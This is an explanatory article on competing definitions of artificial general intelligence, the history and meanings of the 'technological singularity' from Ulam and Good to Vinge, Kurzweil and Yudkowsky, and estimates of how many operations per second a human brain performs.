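# Would artificial general intelligence be a singularity, and what would it mean for machines to reach human processing power?

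## What do people mean by AGI and by the singularity?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs about as well as people across most cognitive tasks. "Technological singularity" is an umbrella term for a technological transition so fast or deep that human affairs could not continue as before. Both terms have several meanings, and the link between them is much stronger for some pairs of meanings than for others. Writers often overlook this and treat building AGI as the singularity itself, or as something that would set it off within weeks.

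A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all domains of interest. Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI, whether humans do most of the work or none of it. Much of the argument about the singularity is about whether that loop would take machines from AGI to superintelligence, and how quickly.

### How good is "about as well as people"?

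Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in an article on military technology. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed" and that could replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. From 2001, Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel spread the term among computer scientists, describing AGI more loosely as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine definitions and near-definitions for Google DeepMind. They point out that Legg and Goertzel did not specify which tasks or which people they meant. Most of the disagreement about AGI comes from different answers to those two questions.

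Morris and colleagues drop Gubrud's comparison with the brain. They argue that because language models became capable without learning in a human-like way, a definition should cover what a system can do and ignore how it does it. By that standard, matching the brain's raw computing power is neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI. They leave out consciousness for the same reason. They do not require a robot body, but they do want "metacognitive" skills, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help.

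"Levels of AGI" defines AGI on a scale. "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled human across a wide range of non-physical tasks. "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most of them, "Expert" AGI the 90th and "Exceptional" AGI the 99th. Superintelligence, the top level, outperforms every human. The percentiles compare the system only with people who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is measured against that of fluent, literate adults. This makes the middle of the scale more demanding than it sounds. A competent accountant is a beginner at most other trades, so a system that matched the median practitioner in most of them would already have a breadth no person has.

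Morris and colleagues think the "Competent" level best fits what earlier writers meant by AGI, but definitions vary widely. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of that year were already AGIs, since they could attempt almost any topic or task. Morris and colleagues rated the same chatbots "Emerging" because they were still unreliable at mathematics and facts. One definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reserves the term for an AI that beats the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, which is close to what other people call superintelligence. People who say that AGI has arrived, or that it is decades away, could be using any of these definitions.

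The scale also has gaps, which its makers admit. They propose no actual test and decline to specify what share of tasks a system must pass, though they guess it will be very high and probably below 100%. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that sorting systems into "narrow" and "general" is too crude, and they propose five grades of generality instead.

### A score out of 100

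*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It bases the tasks on ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of intelligence-test results. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for 10% of the score, and a total of 100% is AGI.

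The test divides each ability into smaller ones and measures those with tasks adapted from the tests psychologists give people. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, is divided into deduction (2 points), induction (4), working out what other people believe (2), planning (1) and adaptation (1). GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, got 7 of the 10 points. It lost half the points for induction and the one point for adaptation, which tests whether the subject can infer an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". In total, GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

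The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, such as what a user told it yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged" and warn that the total can mislead. For example, a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would be crippled in practice by a kind of amnesia. Developers partly hide this gap by having models reread very long documents each time, which helps with an afternoon's work but much less with a job that builds on weeks of experience.

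These scores describe models from 2023 and 2025, so they are a poor guide to the best current systems. The method is less dated, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later Google paper that builds on the *Levels of AGI* scale, also sets out a taxonomy of human cognition for an AGI to match. Some of the choices Hendrycks and colleagues made are still arbitrary. They concede that equal weights are one option among many, and a full score would require high proficiency in all ten areas, which is much more than a college degree requires. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition also leaves open whether a system passes if it performs only when a user prompts it.

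### AGI as an economic fact

OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI in terms of autonomy and economic value, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues place this definition at their "Exceptional" level, far above the median skilled adult.

Hendrycks and colleagues also see two problems with defining AGI by economic value. Some marks of intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear price. And a system produces economic value only once people use it, so a law or a professional body could delay "AGI" for years without changing the system. Profit is an even worse measure. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. They prefer a separate name, "Replacement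 AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

The choice of definition matters a lot for the singularity. Most well-educated adults cannot design a computer chip or run an AI laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues test no specialised professional knowledge, so a machine could in principle score 100% and add little to AI research. They therefore use a separate term, "Recursive AI", for a system that can carry out all AI research and development without human input. They expect that some strategically important kinds of AI may arrive before AGI and others after it. A machine that was excellent at AI research but very poor at remembering yesterday's conversation would not meet their definition of AGI, yet it might do more to bring on a singularity than a machine that did.

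Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three versions of this loop, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it only requires training a new model, whereas expanding chip production requires building factories. Any of these loops can run without causing an explosion if each improvement makes the next one a little harder to find.

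The term "superintelligence" is also ambiguous. Morris and colleagues apply it to a system that outperforms all humans across a wide range of tasks by any margin. The more common definition, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised in 2014, requires the system to outperform humans by a large margin. A machine slightly better than the best human at everything would meet only the first definition, and it is doubtful that it would leave humanity far behind on its own.

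### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the subject through a memorial of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live. He wrote that this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs in their familiar form could not go on. Ulam was paraphrasing, so nobody can be sure that the phrase was von Neumann's. The passage attributes the change to technology in general and mentions neither a date nor thinking machines.

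The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the discussion with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations often leave out that condition. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the timing, but that is little evidence against his argument, which concerns what happens after the machine exists.

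Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" with machine intelligence. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints his recollection that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. It also includes his January 1983 column from the magazine *Omni*, in which he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". An essay from the Long Now Foundation explains that light cannot escape from behind a black hole's boundary, the event horizon, and quotes Stephen Hawking on the singularity at the centre, where the laws of science and the ability to predict the future would break down. As a novelist, Vinge complained that an author setting a story more than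 a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, or the world would no longer be intelligible.

Ten years later, Vinge made the case at length at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Intelligence greater than human would bring this about, and he lists four ways to get it: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks that "wake up", connections between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Only the first is what people now call AGI research. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that, unlike the one Good predicted, has not yet ended.

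Vinge distinguished his view from that of von Neumann, whom he read as still thinking of "normal progress". Without superhuman minds, Vinge thought, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He considered a human-equivalent mind that runs much faster only "weakly" superhuman. Strong superhumanity would require a different kind of mind, which he illustrated with a dog: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" So a machine could match the human brain, run a thousand times faster, and still fall short of what Vinge thought would make the future unknowable.

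Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, took the idea to a mass audience in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. In its opening chapter, which The Kurzweil Library reproduces, he defines the Singularity as a period of technological change so rapid, and so deep in its impact, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Vinge had described it as a point rather than a period. Kurzweil bases his view on his "law of accelerating returns", the thesis that information technology improves exponentially and at a predictable rate. MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) cites his conclusion that the twenty-first century will contain about twenty thousand years of technological advance rather than a hundred.

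Kurzweil's date for the singularity is 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he reached it mostly by extrapolating the price of computer hardware and then guessing how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society on a large scale. He also expected that by 2029 a machine would pass a Turing test, which requires it to pass for human in written conversation. The publisher of his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, says the book describes how human minds will merge with AI "within the next two decades", so his schedule has barely changed in twenty years.

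Kurzweil is less clear about what triggers the Singularity than about when it will happen. In the questions and answers that accompany *The Singularity Is Near*, he calls the merger of people with their technology "just the precursor". He says the Singularity itself comes when machine intelligence redesigns itself in ever quicker cycles, until unenhanced humans can no longer follow. So a book about steady exponential trends ends with something very like Good's intelligence explosion, and with a limit on human understanding similar to Vinge's.

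### Three schools that get in each other's way

That mixture annoyed Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a 2007 piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, he sorted talk of the singularity into three schools and gave each a modest "core" claim and a "strong" one.

The accelerating-change school, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, observes that technology feeds on itself and speeds up, yet people expect the future to bring about as much change as the past did. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so one can predict fairly precisely when AI and other inventions will arrive. Vinge's event-horizon school holds that minds better than human will make the future different in kind from anything before. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict such a future at all, because knowing what a smarter mind would do requires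 being at least that smart. The intelligence-explosion school, in which Yudkowsky puts Good and himself, holds that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Progress would then run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and reach superintelligence before it met physical limits.

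Yudkowsky thinks that the three core claims support one another but that the strong ones contradict one another. Suppose someone extends the historical trend in computer chips to 2099, well past the arrival of AI smarter than people. They are making detailed predictions about a world that, on the strong event-horizon view, nobody can predict. They are also assuming that chips will keep improving at the old human pace, when on the strong explosion view smarter designers would have sped up progress. Dating a technology far beyond smarter-than-human AI therefore depends on both rival schools being wrong, at least in their strong forms.

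Yudkowsky does not spell out how the other two views conflict, but the claim that machines will climb rapidly to superintelligence until physics stops them is itself a prediction about what lies beyond the horizon. The horizon claim looks weakest here. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. He points out that you would have to play at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move. But a spectator who could not predict any of its moves could still have predicted, with some confidence, that it would beat an amateur. We can sometimes forecast what a mind will achieve without knowing how, so "absolutely unpredictable" is probably too strong.

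Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the word "singularity" and calls the event horizon its original meaning. That seems right for the technological singularity as Vinge described it, but Ulam's sentence is a quarter of a century older and is closer to the idea of accelerating change.

### Nine meanings, and the mathematical one

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. He agrees that the three main groupings are accelerating change, a prediction horizon and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Another meaning is simply the emergence of superintelligence, which doesn't require acceleration. Machine ability could rise linearly from such a low start that it looks negligible for decades, then cross the fairly narrow human range in what feels like a jump. Others use the word for a shift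 to a new form of organisation, comparable to the evolution of multicellular life. In that sense, there may already have been several singularities, such as the rise of farming and of industry. Still others mean a crisis caused by growing complexity.

In one usage, almost the reverse of the popular one, the singularity is the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, when progress is fastest and begins to slow. Sandberg mentions one such curve, fitted to the history of physics, with its midpoint in 1925, so the singularity in physics would have happened about a century ago. Yudkowsky has little patience with this usage because nothing seems to follow from it beyond the definition itself.

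In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having a finite, well-defined value, as 1/x does at x = 0. A growth curve has a finite-time singularity if it goes to infinity at a finite date, as C/(T − t) does when t approaches T. An exponential curve has no such singularity because it stays finite at every date, however steep it gets.

Few people, if any, believe that real progress will become infinite. Sandberg regrets that the shared word "singularity" has led critics to dismiss the whole subject as physically impossible. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil could all be right without anything reaching infinity. Sandberg argues that an infinity in a growth model more likely marks the point where the model stops applying and some other kind of growth takes over.

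He adds two distinctions that apply to all the meanings, so people who share a definition of the singularity can still picture very different events. A singularity could be local, with one machine or small group pulling ahead, or global, with the whole economy changing together. It could also be fast or slow, on a timescale anywhere from that of computers to that of history.

Four of the senses do most of the work in arguments about AGI.

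| Sense | Closest source | What would have to happen for it to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Good | AI would have to design better AI, with each round of improvement bringing on a larger or quicker one, until machines far surpassed the best humans. |
| Unpredictability | Vinge | Minds smarter than any human would have to drive events, and forecasts that used to work would have to fail from then on, even for broad outcomes. |
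| Accelerating change | Kurzweil; von Neumann as Ulam reports him | The pace of technological change as a whole would have to keep rising until it transformed human life for good. Superhuman machines could contribute but need not exist. |
| Finite-time singularity | Mathematical growth models; few take it literally | Some measure of progress would have to follow a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and stay on it right up to that date. |

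## How much computing does a human brain do?

Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec both forecast the arrival of human-level machines partly by working out when computers would match the brain's processing power. That power is hard to measure because nobody knows how to count the operations a brain performs. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* collects estimates of the computing needed to replicate what the brain does. They range from 10¹² (a trillion) to 10²⁸ operations per second, so the highest is ten thousand trillion times the lowest.

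Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, tried to narrow that range. A philosopher by training, he consulted more than 30 experts and did the work for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He measured computing in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (arithmetic operations on a pair of numbers in computer format) that a machine does each second. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. The figure covers the computing needed to run such a system, but not to train it.

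He compares the problem to planning a bridge when you know of only one other bridge across the river. If you count its bricks, you learn how many are enough, but not the fewest that would do. For the same reason, he avoids calling any figure "equivalent" to the brain, a phrase with no single clear meaning.

He considered four methods. The mechanistic method adds up the arithmetic needed to imitate the brain's cells. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job machines can already roughly do, and scales up the computing those machines use to the whole brain. The limit method uses the physics of energy, and the communication method uses how fast signals move around the brain.

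### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A human brain contains about 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a long fibre called the axon. The axon's branches meet other neurons at junctions called synapses. When a spike arrives, the synapse can release chemicals that cross a tiny gap and push the receiving neuron's voltage up or down, usually at one of its branching input fibres, the dendrites. Neuroscientists summarise the size of that push as the synapse's weight. Weights change with experience, and most researchers think the brain stores memories largely in them.

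### Multiplying synapses by spikes

Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method. It assumes that a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model could therefore leave out most of a neuron's chemistry, as long as it sent the right signals.

Carlsmith starts by estimating how often spikes arrive at synapses. Most estimates give each neuron an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in the whole brain. The average firing rate is less certain. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, and the experts he spoke to tended to assume an average of 1 to 10. But recordings may favour the most active cells, and the brain's energy supply limits how often neurons can fire. Peter Lennie used that supply in 2003 to estimate that neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, average only 0.16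 spikes per second. His estimate rose to 0.94 when he chose assumptions that all understate the energy a spike uses. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second.

Carlsmith then needs a figure for the arithmetic that each arriving spike requires. The simplest estimate is one FLOP, to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. That addition needn't be very precise, since studies suggest that a synapse's strength carries only a few bits of information. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) But this estimate ignores that synapses release their chemicals partly at random and that a spike's effect takes time to build up and fade. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted 40 FLOP for this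 rise and fall alone. Carlsmith's upper figure is 100 FLOP per spike, which covers Sarpeshkar's estimate and leaves room for other complications.

The whole calculation is then:

- **Low end:** 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- **High end:** 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP per spike = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The two ends of the range differ by a factor of 10,000. The synapse count and the firing rate each contribute a factor of 10. The other factor of 100 comes from the FLOP per spike, which nobody can measure directly because it depends on how much biological detail matters.

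The calculation also assumes that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, that means 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, or 1,000 to 10,000 times the number of spikes. Carlsmith sees the extra work as an engineering problem rather than a basic feature of what the brain does. That seems reasonable, but it makes the estimate depend heavily on a judgement about simulation methods.

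### Firing, learning and slower signals

A model of the brain also has to compute whether each neuron fires. Neurons are far fewer than synapses, but a model may have to check every neuron at every time step, so this can still take a lot of computing. The amount depends on the model. The simple rule common in artificial neural networks, applied every 10 milliseconds, needs about 10¹³ FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. A model by Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many more of the firing patterns of real neurons, needs about 10¹⁵. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a classic description of how electrical currents cross a neuron's membrane, need about 10¹⁷. Carlsmith thinks those equations are overkill for capturing what matters to the brain's performance, so he gives firing the same range as synapses, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

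Learning is one of Carlsmith's largest uncertainties, because neuroscientists have no agreed model of how the brain does it. Some of the physical changes are slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, appeared or vanished over two weeks. Other changes are fast and depend on timing to within a few milliseconds. In artificial networks, the usual learning method roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network, and several experts thought a similar increase was a reasonable guess for the brain. Carlsmith concludes that 1 to 100 FLOP per spike would probably cover learning too. The doubling is well established for artificial networks, but researchers still dispute whether the brain learns in a similar way.

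The brain also has other kinds of signal. Neurons release larger molecules called neuropeptides, which drift through the space between cells, and star-shaped cells called astrocytes detect and influence activity at synapses. Some of these signals clearly matter to behaviour, but Carlsmith argues that these signals add little arithmetic because they are slower, rarer or less precisely aimed than spikes. For example, it may take several hundred spikes to release one packet of neuropeptide.

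His overall mechanistic range therefore stays at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but it is unclear how much to trust this estimate. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and lack of computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience techniques on a simulated microprocessor, which they could observe completely. They found interesting patterns but could not work out how the chip organised its processing. Even far better brain recordings might therefore not show which details a model needs.

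### Scaling up from the eye

The functional method avoids some of these problems because it starts from what part of the brain does. Carlsmith applies it to the retina in his summary of the project, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). The retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does the first stage of visual processing and sends the results to the brain along about a million fibres.

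Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's job with 10⁹ calculations per second, assuming that job is to detect edges and motion. The whole brain is 1,000 to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the brain. But the retina can also anticipate motion, adapt to different lighting and signal that something expected has failed to appear. More recent neural networks that predict the retina's output would need around 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain.

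So the two approaches give estimates that differ by a factor of at least 10,000 even for the retina, whose inputs and outputs scientists can measure. Moravec's figure leaves out some of what the retina does, while the networks may well use more arithmetic than the task requires. The retina is also more specialised than most of the brain and changes less with experience. Carlsmith treats the higher figures as only weak evidence that his mechanistic range is too low.

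He also bases an estimate on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten images per second, so matching them takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle case, he assumes that fully human performance would take 100 times as much computing, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and that the task uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, which is 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain's. Dividing 10¹² FLOP/s by that share of the brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. His other assumptions widen the range to between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷. This overlaps closely with the mechanistic estimate, but he calls his key inputs "very made-up", so the agreement is weak evidence.

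### Limits from energy and wiring

The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for a perfectly efficient computer to do about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if each FLOP erases one bit, or about 10²¹ if each erases eight.

This figure is a firm ceiling on the computing needed to match a brain only if imitating the brain takes no more FLOP than the number of bits the brain erases. That isn't guaranteed, because the brain need not work by anything resembling a FLOP, and in theory a computer can carry out very complicated calculations while erasing almost nothing. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that imitating the brain takes far fewer FLOP than that, and he finds it unlikely that the requirement exceeds the limit.

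AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* applies the communication method using the traversed edges per second (TEPS) benchmark. It measures how fast a computer can follow the links in a huge random network, a task that depends more on moving information than on arithmetic. In the brain, the links are synapses, and a spike crossing a synapse counts as one traversal. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the brain makes between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ traversals per second. The supercomputers in the comparison did roughly 500 to 600 FLOP for every link they followed. If brains had the same ratio, they would perform about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

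AI Impacts presents this as a fairly independent check on estimates based on computation, but it is less independent than it looks because the mechanistic calculation also starts by multiplying the number of synapses by their firing rate. The mechanistic calculation then assumes 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, while this estimate uses 500 to 600, a figure based on how engineers balanced the parts of a few supercomputers. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, judged that the brain's capacity for moving information was no better than that of a single graphics chip, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less.

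Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. A $10,000 graphics chip of the time could perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The probabilities are his personal judgements, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

### Why the estimates differ by so much

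Much of the spread comes from people estimating different things. In 1988, Moravec scaled up from the retina to estimate that doing the brain's job would take 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Eric Drexler compared AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar tasks, and concluded in the 2010s that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity. In 2005, Kurzweil got 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ by scaling up from computer models of hearing and of the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement. He also gave an upper figure of 10¹⁹ for a simulation detailed enough to capture someone's personality.

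In their 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a more demanding goal, whole brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a brain on a computer. The computing power required depends on how detailed the copy has to be, and participants in their workshop thought three levels of detail were the most plausible.

| Estimate | What the computing is for | Operations per second |
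|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Doing the brain's job, scaled up from the retina | 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Doing the brain's job, scaled up from models of two brain systems | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Carlsmith | Performing the brain's tasks, from its cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| AI Impacts | Matching the brain's internal communication on a supercomputer | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Simulating one person's personality | up to 10¹⁹ |
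| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Copying the brain as a network of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Copying the electrical behaviour of its cells in detail | 10²² |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Copying the chemistry inside its cells as well | 10²⁵ |

The same gap would appear with a pocket calculator. A phone can do everything the calculator does using very little of its processing power, but simulating the current through each of the calculator's transistors would take far more arithmetic than the calculator performs. So simulating the brain's chemistry could need 10²⁵ FLOP/s even if a machine could do the same tasks with 10¹⁵. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures are also rough. Carlsmith points out that the method used elsewhere in their chart would give 10¹⁹ where they list 10¹⁸.

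Some of the disagreement is real, though. Many authors have multiplied the number of synapses by a firing rate and some unit of computation, and their answers still range from 10¹² to 10¹⁷, mainly because they assume different synapse counts and firing rates. In 1998, for instance, Bostrom assumed 100 spikes per second, which on Lennie's figures would take far more energy than the whole body uses. The estimates that do agree don't add much support to one another either, because they share a method and an error in it would affect them all.

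### What could push the figure up or down

Work on single neurons provides evidence for a much higher figure. Carlsmith discusses a 2020 paper in which Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each to get the timing right to the millisecond. Running it takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If every neuron in the brain needed such a network, the total would be about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times Carlsmith's central figure.

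Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, which makes a neuron's inputs interact in complicated ways. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed its effects from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. But their result is an upper bound, and they thought a smaller network might well do the same job. They also predicted the neuron's voltage very precisely, and the brain may not need that much precision to perform as it does. Nor does being hard to predict necessarily mean that something is doing useful computation. Carlsmith notes that a hurricane can't do the work of the supercomputer it may take to predict it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a good test, which is to teach a single living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figure.

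There is also an argument that dendrites can't add very much computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes 1 FLOP, and deciding on an output takes 10. A neuron that simply sums its inputs then needs 1,010 FLOP. If the dendrites instead form ten branches, each of which processes 100 inputs before passing on a result, the total is 1,120. Because dendrites branch like a tree, there can't be more branch points than inputs, so the total can rise only about elevenfold. But this calculation covers only one time-step. If a model had to recompute the branches every millisecond, whether or not spikes arrived, the extra computation could be 100 or 1,000 times the original amount.

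Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure stronger overall. Neurons are noisy, many may be redundant, and the activity of large groups often varies together in simple ways, so modelling each cell separately could be wasteful. The brain also evolved with slow, unreliable parts and a limited energy supply, and its design could never be restarted from scratch. An engineer without those constraints might do the same job with less computation.

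Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, dispute the claim that neurons are noisy and redundant. They argue that single neurons are precise. One optic nerve fibre can signal when its preferred feature appears to within a millisecond, and a typical neuron conveys about two bits of information per spike. They also find little redundancy. In the primate retina, only one neuron of each type covers each point of the visual field, and a small stroke in the visual cortex can cause partial blindness. If they are right, one popular argument for a lower figure is weaker than it seems, though the argument from evolution still holds.

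### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister calculate from human behaviour that people take in and act on only about 10 bits of information per second. An expert typist, for example, types 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

Typing might be slow because fingers are slow, so the researchers also looked at tasks that depend mainly on perception. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record-holder took in the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds reached about 18 bits per second.

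The senses take in far more. A single light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister conclude that the brain takes in about 100 million times as much information as it uses to control behaviour, and they cannot explain why the ratio is so large. The ratio depends on where one measures the input. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), which notes that the 10-bit figure is contested, gives an estimate of about 10⁷ bits per second for the signal leaving the retina. With that estimate, the ratio for vision is closer to a million.

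*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) defines the behavioural rate as the amount of uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person eliminates each second. When someone types, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, but slight differences in how hard they press it don't, even though the brain has to control the finger. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but he thought that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Leaving out these processes is an important limit because a large share of the brain's work may go into keeping the body upright and moving.

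Estimates of the speed also vary. The rates that Zheng and Meister collected run from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 39 for speech and as much as 50 for recognising objects, although Scientific American described the speed as fixed. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, varied how uncertain and how brief a stimulus was. They put the capacity of cognitive control, the process that selects what reaches the conscious mind, at only 3 to 4 bits per second. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, had people follow a target and found that their rate of processing surprises rose with the difficulty of the task. So 10 bits per second is best read as an order of magnitude, though a factor of five hardly matters against a ratio of a million or more.

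Producing 10 bits of behaviour per second can take far more than 10 FLOP/s, because bits measure how much a person's choice narrows down the possibilities, while FLOP measure the computation needed to make that choice. Even a short answer can take a great deal of computation. Carlsmith points out that factoring RSA-240, a number about 800 bits long, took roughly 900 years of processor time. If the brain does perform the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it uses about 10¹⁴ FLOP for each bit of behaviour.

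Zheng and Meister apply the same reasoning to memory. The brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, at about 5 bits each, could hold around 50 terabytes. But a person who absorbed 10 bits per second day and night for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes, and the human genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes. The brain would then have about 10,000 times more storage than it could ever fill. This assumes that almost nothing enters the brain except through the slow conscious channel. Zheng and Meister defend that assumption by arguing that what the visual system learns unconsciously about the general look of the world amounts to only a few bits. Their argument covers simple statistics such as the angles of edges, but it seems less convincing for skills such as balance, which people learn without being able to describe them.

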